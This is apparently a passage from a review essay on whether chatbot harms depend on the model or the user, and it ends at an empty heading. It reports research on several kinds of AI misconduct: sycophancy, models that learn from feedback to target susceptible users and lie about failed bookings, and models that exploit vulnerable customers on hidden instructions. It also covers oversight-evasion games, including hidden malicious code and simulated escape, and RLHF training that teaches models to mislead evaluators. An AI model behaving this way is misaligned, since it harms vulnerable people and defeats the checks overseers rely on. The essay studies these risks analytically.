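Without a user profile, Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models. With one, its rate of sycophancy rose to about 75%, well above that of GPT 5.1. This reversal in rank doesn't quite support the user-centred view, because it came from giving the chatbot a memory, not from changing the sort of person using it. Jain and colleagues found no significant effect of gender or political views, although 38 students are too few to rule one out. They also suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may have had more influence than the profile's contents.

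Memory also gives models new things to be sycophantic about. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model will go along with a user who refers to an earlier conversation that never happened.

### Models trained to sound warm

Developers increasingly want their models to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They rewrote the models' replies in real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. Then they asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers, including medical questions, and sometimes added a sentence about how the user felt.

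| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |

The effect of switching from the original model to the warm one depends on the user's apparent state of mind, so model and user interact on the additive scale. But the "user" was only a sentence attached to a test question, so the experiment shows how models respond to expressions of sadness, not how sad people fare. Training three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style did no comparable damage, which suggests that the damage came from warmth and not from retraining in general.

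Standard tests would not have revealed most of this. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about as well in general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower in general knowledge. A developer who compared only these results would have concluded that the training had changed little besides the models' manner.

### Learning whom to manipulate

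In the warmth experiment, researchers chose the model's style, and the errors were a side effect. A model can also learn by trial and error which users reward bad behaviour. Developers have mostly trained models on ratings from paid annotators, but ordinary users give companies plenty of thumbs-up ratings for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, investigated what a model might learn from this feedback.

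The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to these users in therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, political questions and advice about risky decisions. The users rated its replies, and training then made the well-rated replies more likely. In the first experiments, harmful replies could earn good ratings from every user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence to do so, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

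Not all real users reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues split the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Most rewarded sound advice, while a minority rewarded the model for encouraging whatever harmful act they were considering. The background text about each user contained hints about their group, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. It did so even when it wasn't told that these users were gullible.

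It may seem surprising that such a small group could have this effect. If a share v of users is susceptible, the reward that training tries to maximise is

average reward = (1 − v) × reward from most users + v × reward from susceptible users

A model that can tell the groups apart can treat each one differently, and it gets the highest average by pleasing both. A small v may slow down learning, but exploiting the few still raises the average. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have to treat everyone alike, so manipulation would raise its average only if the gain from the few outweighed the loss from everyone else. The ability to tell users apart therefore makes this failure possible, and it will probably improve as models become more capable. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concedes that a model which knows a user's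 values and emotional weaknesses could tailor manipulation to them.

Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up three-quarters of the data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

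Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't expose the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as it had before training. Williams and colleagues could catch the more blatant behaviour by having a language model check conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has access to such conversations.

No real person took part in these experiments, and the models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that user feedback can teach a model to target people, but not that this has happened in any product.

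### Evidence since 2024

The argument assumes that some real users reward replies that are bad for them, and later work supports that assumption. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people clearly preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, even though it made their judgement worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

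*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model repeat false information to everybody. The risk to one user can therefore depend on other users, and r(c, u) leaves this out.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues dispute the broader idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter. In three large collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the preference was often strongest when the user was right. This weakens the common explanation of sycophancy but doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues, whose result holds even if only a small minority of users reward bad replies. The results also varied between collections. When a user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, raters on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, favoured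 the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while raters in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Models can also target vulnerable people without any special training, if a business tells them what to sell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, asked 15 models to recommend one of two options in everyday decisions, such as a voucher or a refund. They then instructed each model, in text hidden from the customer, to promote the other option. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now."

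The researchers then measured how often replies used this sentence as a reason to take the promoted option:

targeting = (rise in exploitation when the customer is vulnerable) − (rise when the customer is not)

Fourteen models promoted the option, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Targeting in the nine open models was 10.4 points for money troubles and 6.7 for distress, compared with 21.6 and 19.4 in the newest Gemini model. The open models exploited customers slightly less when they admitted to knowing little than when they claimed knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the option, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit a remark about money when the customer was short of money.

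This study shows commercial models using what a user disclosed against that user, which Williams and colleagues had found only in models they had trained themselves. It doesn't replicate their work, because the goal came from an instruction and not from training on feedback. The customers here were synthetic too, and nobody measured whether real ones would have taken the advice.

### Whether conduct is a property of the model

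Average scores can hide differences in how a model behaves towards different users. For example, model A might give harmful advice in 1% of conversations, whoever the user is, while model B gives it in 0.1% of conversations with most users but in 40% of those with a susceptible 2%. B's average is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 0.9%, so B looks slightly safer than A even though it gives susceptible users harmful advice forty times as often. If the test questions contain no signs that the user is susceptible, B's measured rate will be only 0.1%.

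A defender of the capability-centred view can reply that B was badly tested. A model is a fixed function that turns text into replies, and the user's messages are part of that text. If a model flatters people who sound sad, that is a fact about the model, just as swaying in high wind is a fact about a bridge. Evaluators can discover it by trying many inputs, without recruiting any users. *StabilityBench* (2026) does this systematically by turning single test questions into conversations that vary in style and in hints about the user's background.

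The reply is right that the behaviour comes from the model. Most of the experiments described here had no human users, yet they still showed large differences in how models treat people. Jiang and colleagues gave the newest Gemini model and GPT-6.1 Sol the same kinds of customers, and only Gemini exploited them extensively. This is good news for developers, because they can retrain a model but can't make its users less vulnerable.

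However, these tests measure a propensity rather than a capability. The warm models had almost the same capability scores as the originals but treated sad users worse. Better technology doesn't reliably improve or worsen conduct either. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, targeting disappeared in newer GPT models but was extensive in the newest Gemini model. The reply therefore gives a good reason to test models but much less reason to rely on capability scores, because a capability threshold can't replace a test of how a model treats different people.

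Testing many inputs works only if the tests include the right ones. Thirteen yes-or-no traits already make 8,192 combinations, and the cue that changes the model's behavior may not be among them. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to spot exploitative replies. The classifiers scored 84 when their training covered every vulnerability and 73 on one they hadn't seen, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Evaluators then have to report results by group, because even an average over thousands of inputs can hide how a model behaves towards a small group.

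Tests also have to cover the product people will use, not just the bare model. Adding a memory profile moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from the least sycophantic of five models to one of the most, and one hidden sentence from a business made helpful assistants manipulative. A developer can test its own memory feature but may never see the instructions that other companies write.

Tests of a model's replies also can't measure how people respond to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) ran experiments with people in Britain, India and the United States. It measured how often a model tried to manipulate them separately from how much the model changed their beliefs and behaviour. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. A model that gave everyone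 identical answers could still harm some people more than others.

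## Whether the same model harms some users more than others

*Safe for Whom?* took advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept each answer fixed while changing only the person who received it. The researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to turn them into general questions that did not identify the person asking, six on each of eight themes, such as managing debt. Professionals with experience of healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and specified 14 details about each, including income and debts.

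Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, based on how likely harm was, how bad it would be and whether the answer contained adequate warnings. It rated every answer first for a generic user and then for a particular client.

| What the judge knew | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | about 5 | about 5 |
| Low-vulnerability client | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
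| Medium-vulnerability client | about 4 | about 5 |
| High-vulnerability client | about 3 | about 3 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and a 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The answers were the same in both rounds, so the two-point drop for highly vulnerable clients comes entirely from how the judge expected the advice to affect them, not from the models treating them worse.

This is a difference between users, the weakest of the three ways risk can depend on the user. Scores fell by roughly the same amount for all three models, so there is little sign of an interaction between model and user. A developer who accepted these figures could test a model with a generic user and subtract two points from its score for the most vulnerable users.

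### Telling the model more

In real life, people often mention their circumstances, and a model might then give better advice. The researchers therefore added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts in two ways. They asked professionals which ones mattered most for safety, and for each theme they asked 100 regular language model users which ones they would be most likely to mention.

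With these additions, the scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the client. Who had chosen the facts made no significant difference, because the two lists were nearly the same. On health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts appeared on both lists. Users apparently know what an adviser would need to hear, or at least say they would mention it, but they may not do so when they are worried and typing quickly.

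The main weakness is the judge, a language model whose ratings nobody checked against those of human experts. After reading about a client's illness and debts, it may mark down any general advice, whether or not the advice would hurt that person. *Safe for Whom?* itself advises caution about the exact size of the gap. The direction is more believable, since the gap appeared with every model and in both subjects. But the professionals had instructions to give highly vulnerable clients several compounding problems, and there were only three such clients per theme. The two-point drop therefore applies to people in serious trouble and is little help in estimating how many of them there are.

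### Conversations that feed an illness

Testing single answers misses harm that builds up as user and model respond to each other. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues looked for what they call vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops. Reassurance and enthusiasm are good qualities in most conversations, but they can worsen some users' symptoms. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether a surface is contaminated, and the chatbot reassures them. They feel brief relief and learn to ask again, which keeps the compulsion going. Someone in a manic state describes exciting plans that leave no time for sleep, and the chatbot's enthusiasm encourages them to sleep even less.

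The researchers built 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, meaning a fear of abandonment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or permission to do something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another Claude model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

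The chatbots behaved worst towards simulated users with psychosis or mania and best towards those with OCD. Their behaviour also depended on which of six things the user wanted, and this effect differed by illness. They behaved especially badly towards depressed users who wanted their suffering glorified, manic users who played down their symptoms, and users with psychosis who wanted to depend on the chatbot. They behaved much better towards simulated healthy adults who wanted the same six things.

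Unlike *Safe for Whom?*, this audit found a clear interaction between model and user. Grok 3 and Grok 4 behaved about as well as the other chatbots towards users with OCD, but far worse towards users with mania. The interaction holds whether risks are compared by difference or by ratio, because both measures change when two models pose equal risk to one group and unequal risk to another.

### Did the ranking change?

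An interaction of this kind can occur without reversing the models' ranking. Grok, for example, went from roughly level with the others to well behind them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02 across the 30 profiles on a scale that starts at 1. The next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. Allowing for rounding, Claude's averages with the 30 profiles exceed the minimum by at most 0.75 points in total (30 × 0.025), so its average with any one profile can't have been higher than about 1.8. Another chatbot could therefore have beaten it with a particular profile only by a margin too small to matter.

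The researchers found that models judged their own output more leniently than other models judged it, so a Claude judge might favour Claude. When GPT-5 played both the user and the judge, Claude's average rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

Reversals are more plausible among mid-ranked models. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), an earlier version of the study, describes GPT-4o as riskier with users who wanted help with risky actions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro as comparatively safe with those users but riskier with users who wanted to depend on it. Two models with opposite weaknesses will swap ranks between user types if their overall risk levels are close enough. The audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues shows an interaction, but they did not test for such swaps, so a reversal remains possible. They warn that leaderboards can mislead unless they show which users a model fails.

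### How far to trust the audit

The simulated users had instructions to draw out bad behaviour, and a conversation ended once they succeeded. The scores therefore measure how badly a chatbot behaves under pressure, not how often it causes harm in ordinary use. The researchers also tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the extra filters and memory of the consumer products.

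The audit has better human validation than *Safe for Whom?* does. Twenty-seven doctors rated samples of the conversations without knowing which chatbot they were reading. Their scores correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The judge was thus about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors didn't agree very much on what counts as concerning. Only ten of them gave their specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. However, a psychiatrist on the research team separately scored a third of the conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did.

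The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) records one reviewer's objection that conversations could get worse without any feedback loop, if the chatbot simply escalated whatever the user wrote. The researchers responded with an experiment on 482 conversations that had started to go wrong. Rewriting the user's last message to be calmer made the chatbot's next reply safer. Rewriting one of the chatbot's own replies also made its later replies safer, by about 0.4 points on average over the next five exchanges. Each side's messages affect what follows, so a developer can interrupt the process by changing only the chatbot's replies.

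Another reviewer noted that friends and relatives who know nothing about OCD usually offer reassurance too, and asked whether people expect AI to do better. This question is about marginal risk, since a chatbot adds little if a friend or relative would have given the same reassurance. The researchers answer that a chatbot is always available and often seems authoritative, so it should avoid patterns that clinicians know to be harmful. Availability seems the stronger reason, because friends and relatives can't offer reassurance at all hours.

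All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones were generally safer than their predecessors, apart from Grok. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots continue 677 conversation histories made from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, in which long conversations with a chatbot strengthen a false belief. The chatbots still showed behaviour characteristic of such spirals. This test can compare models, but it can't show how differently other users would have fared, because every transcript came from someone who had reported a spiral.

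Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. In these tests too, the chatbots' performance "degraded dramatically" in longer exchanges, according to Harrison Dupré in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. To find out whether teenagers are at more risk than adults, someone would have to run the same conversations with both.

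### How many people are affected

Simulations can show that a chatbot behaves dangerously towards a type of user, but not how many such users exist or what happens to them. The largest figures come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of the company's weekly users showed certain signs.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number per billion users |
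|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

The groups overlap, and the first two rows measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Any product that is popular enough will have some users with psychosis. The figures are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users as possibly psychotic or manic, false alarms would make up about 70% of the 0.07% in the table. OpenAI warns that small changes in method could change its estimates considerably.

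Hospital records provide something closer to a count of harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to the notes, using a chatbot had made psychosis worse in 28 of these patients (0.013%).

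This is probably an undercount, since a case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician recorded it. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's 0.07%. But their figure is the share of a hospital's patients over more than three years, and OpenAI's is the share of a product's users in a single week, so even an exact match would mean little.

In 18 of the 28 cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Yet 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients with psychosis who had used chatbots without harm (3 of 17). A rule that protected only people with a known psychotic illness would therefore have missed most of the 28. A broader rule might have protected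 more of them, because 25 had taken psychiatric medication before.

### Whether healthy people can spiral too

A theoretical paper suggests that chatbots can harm people who aren't already ill, which would weaken the user-centred view. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and still ends up confident of something false. According to the paper, a chatbot can cause this without lying, by presenting only facts that support what the user already suspects.

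Suppose a user gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 9. The chatbot then mentions a true fact that is twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true as if it is false. By the rules of probability, the user should double the odds, to 2 to 9. After five such facts the odds are 32 to 9, and the user is 78% confident. This reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked the facts at random, as the user assumes. But it picked them because they fitted the theory, and it could have found five whether or not the theory was true, so they aren't evidence for it.

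This explains how an ordinary person could be drawn in, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. The paper reports that the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300, and that journalists had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. The paper also describes an accountant who had started using a chatbot for office work. People volunteer these cases, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Hospital records have the opposite bias, because they include only people who got psychiatric care and omit those who lost a few months to a false theory and then recovered.

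The two kinds of evidence are consistent if a selective chatbot can mislead almost anyone, but people differ greatly in how far it misleads them and how much harm they suffer. A healthy person might believe for some weeks that they have made a discovery in physics. Someone in the early stages of psychosis might come to believe that their neighbours are watching them, and act on it.

### Which comes first, the chatbot or the distress?

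Surveys repeatedly find that heavier AI users have worse mental health. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, those who used AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, and the link was stronger in younger users. AI might be making people depressed, or depressed people might turn to AI more.

The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. An odds ratio has the same value whichever variable is treated as the cause. Suppose AI has no effect on mood, but 12.6% of depressed people use it every day, compared with 10% of everyone else. The odds of daily use are then 30% higher among depressed people (0.126/0.874 divided by 0.1/0.9), so the odds of depression are also 30% higher among daily users. A difference of less than three percentage points in how many people take up daily use could therefore produce the whole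 result.

Studies that follow the same people over time help somewhat, but their results conflict. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health later. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained companionship with a chatbot did predict lower well-being, through less contact with people. People who used a chatbot intensively at the first survey were also more likely to use it for companionship at the second, so some users may drift into companionship without seeking it.

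Vulnerable people don't always fare worse. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger for people with few human ties. But among those who used AI this way, people who depended on it emotionally were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between AI companions and well-being was most positive for the loneliest people. If these patterns reflect cause and effect, loneliness makes a chatbot more valuable to some people and more dangerous to others, and a developer who restricted it for all lonely users would take it from those who benefit most. But neither study was an experiment, so contented people may simply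 have been more willing to try an AI companion.

### What happened when researchers assigned AI at random

Randomised trials remove this uncertainty because they assign people to chatbots at random. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults, chosen to match the population, each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

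People who got the warmer versions became more attached, and were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. But the warm versions' appeal faded. People at first found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they like less and less. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's mental or social health.

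These were ordinary adults, so people don't have to be vulnerable to grow attached to a model. Their attachment depended on the model's warmth, a propensity that developers can turn up or down, and was strongest with moderately warm versions. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models and found that AI companies have been making their models warmer every year. However, attachment isn't the same as harm, and we can learn little from a trial of healthy volunteers about the small group at risk of what Bengio and colleagues call emotional dependence, which involves craving, submission and self-deception.

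Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away instead. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, about enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended, though only 442 participants answered that survey.

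People who had held an account for longer gained significantly more from giving up AI, but people who used it more each day gained no more than lighter users. The comparison was between having AI and losing it, so this result doesn't show whether the choice of model affects some users more than others. Long use itself may not explain the larger gain. Who lost access was random, but who had signed up early was not, and early users may differ from others in age, job or temperament.

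To join, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This probably excluded those most dependent on it, so the trial can't rule out much larger effects in the people we worry about most. No trial is likely to settle what chatbots do to people in a psychotic or suicidal crisis, since it would be unethical to assign them a chatbot that might make the crisis worse.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is some evidence against the idea that chatbots are addictive.

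### Persuasion as a separate test

Political persuasion is easier to study because researchers can ethically try to change people's minds on issues such as taxes. They can also vary the model and the listener separately, and ask listeners whether their views changed.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest such experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect. This training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling a model how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Personalisation, which adapts the arguments to what the model knows about the listener, had a smaller effect than either. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with information. The methods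 that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

It would be easy to conclude that the listener hardly matters, but this doesn't follow. In a simple account, how far someone's opinion moves depends on three things:

change of opinion = persuasiveness of the model × openness of the listener + fit between argument and listener

Personalisation affects the last term, the fit between argument and listener, which Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest is small. Listeners could still vary enormously in how open they are. If they do, a more persuasive model moves open-minded people much further and stubborn people barely at all, so model and listener interact when persuasion is measured in points. But as long as the fit term is small, the more persuasive model is more persuasive with everyone. Each model could then have a single persuasion score for all listeners, though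 the score would reflect the model's training at least as much as its general ability.

Later work suggests that audiences do differ. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. The chatbots moved opposing voters by up to about 4 points out of 100 in the American presidential race, and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. Americans may be less open to persuasion, or they may have already heard the arguments about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Comparing countries can't separate these explanations, because both the voters and the candidates differed.

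### Small harms and a very large audience

A model could harm thousands of people one at a time, although developers usually picture thousands of deaths as the result of one event, such as an epidemic. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that even a modest risk per conversation matters when millions of people bring their troubles to chatbots.

On OpenAI's figures, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in 500 of them died because of a chatbot's bad replies, a rate chosen purely for illustration, that would be 3,000 deaths, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Good replies that saved the lives of one in 500 would prevent the same number of deaths. Nobody knows either rate, and the 14 deaths linked to delusional spirals are far too few and too poorly understood to provide an estimate.

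Even so, capability thresholds can miss this possible harm, because a model needs no dangerous capability to agree with a delusion or encourage despair. When clinicians compared two models' replies to people in serious distress, GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, the less capable model. A weaker model can be more dangerous in this area, and a company that looked only for growing capabilities would miss that risk.

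A single update to a model can also quickly change how much harm it does across many users. A bad therapist affects a few dozen patients, and other therapists make different mistakes. When a company updates its default model, millions of people get the same mistakes at once. This makes the danger greater but also easier to remove. On OpenAI's test of difficult mental health conversations, GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time in August 2025 and 92% after an update that October, though nothing about the users had changed. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the test, and chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the figures don't describe everyday use.

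Persuasion could do large-scale damage even if no user were unusually vulnerable. Unlike a delusion, which can ruin a person's life, a one-point shift in political opinion does the person no noticeable harm. But if a widely used model moved most of its users by a point in the same direction, it could decide a close election. Protecting the most vulnerable users would do little to prevent that, because the effect would come from small changes in many other users.

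## Whether safety depends on how well a person can check the model

A model that can persuade voters may also persuade the person whose job is to check its work. A misaligned answer or action, or an ordinary mistake, does harm only if the checker misses it. How much the checker misses may depend on the gap between the model's ability and their own, in which case the checker's skill affects the risk. But models may become so much more capable than people that no one catches much, and then the risk would depend on the model alone.

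### Supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor

Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it aims to design procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that each debater will expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

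*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) based a research programme on sandwiching, an idea Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's ability falls between that of non-experts, who can't do the task or judge the result unaided, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts first use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable work from the model. The experts then compare the outcome with what the model does under their own careful supervision. The researchers improve the technique and repeat the process. In the first trial, on two sets of hard questions, the technique was simply to let people draw out the model's knowledge in conversation. It worked imperfectly but surprisingly well.

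*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between the alignment that non-experts and experts achieve. Both groups use the same model, so the gap also measures how much the checker matters. A technique that closed the gap would make the checker's expertise irrelevant without changing the model's capability. But this comparison, called sandwiching, works only while somebody can still judge the model's output reliably.

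### Oversight as a contest between two ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get round it. Each player has an Elo rating, like a chess player. If the overseer's rating is O and the model's is M, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. An overseer who is 400 points behind has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. Only the gap matters, so the chance is the same with ratings of 1,000 and 1,400 as with 2,000 and 2,400.

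Engels and colleagues give every model two chess-style ratings for each game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. They relate both to the model's general ability, which they measure by its Chatbot Arena rating. Below some level of general ability, a model plays the game very badly, and small gains in ability don't help. Above that level, its game rating rises linearly with general ability until it plays as well as anyone can, then levels off.

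The effect of a 400-point gap in general ability therefore depends on how much each point adds to the model's evading rating. Suppose that a model and its overseer are evenly matched, and the model then gains 400 points of general ability. If each point adds α points to its evading rating, the overseer's chance of success falls to 1 / (1 + 10^α), which is 36% if α is 0.25, 9% if α is 1 and 1% if α is 2.

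Engels and colleagues estimated these slopes from four games between language models. In the debate game, judges with more general ability performed better, but debaters with more ability were no more persuasive. In a game where an attacker hides a malicious function in a program, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers wrote more code that worked, but they didn't hide it any better.

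The researchers then calculated the chance of success if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which oversaw a stronger one still, up to a model 400 points above the first overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps, the chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. A judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks.

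No people took part, and the models evaded oversight because they were prompted to, so these percentages don't apply to human checkers. The formula is still useful for seeing when differences between people would matter. For example, two checkers might have ratings 200 points apart.

| Model's rating compared with the better checker's | Missed by the better checker | Missed by the weaker checker | Difference |
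|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 9% | 24% | 15 points |
| Equal | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| 400 points higher | 91% | 97% | 6 points |
| 800 points higher | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |

Who does the checking matters a great deal in the first two rows, as the user-centred view predicts. It hardly matters in the last row, whether we compare the checkers by difference or by ratio, and the capability-centred view is right there for practical purposes. An employer in the second row could cut the harm by a third by hiring the better checker, but one in the last row would have to change the method of oversight or use a different model.

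### Answers that look right

Training can make a model harder to check without making it more capable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two small models of 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train on automatic ratings that imitate human ones. Wen and colleagues did the same, then had people judge the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

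| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests like those evaluators write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models answered better and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

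In terms of the Elo formula, the models' ratings for evading checks rose while their ability at the task stayed the same, so a capability score would not have shown the change. The experiment can't show whether better checkers would have resisted, because the researchers recruited people of similar skill. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found that training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

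People can struggle to spot errors even from models that are years out of date. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short lines of code, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that state conditions a program's output must satisfy. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct lines as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and felt equally sure in both cases. Written explanations didn't help overall. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation.

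### Approving, interrupting and noticing

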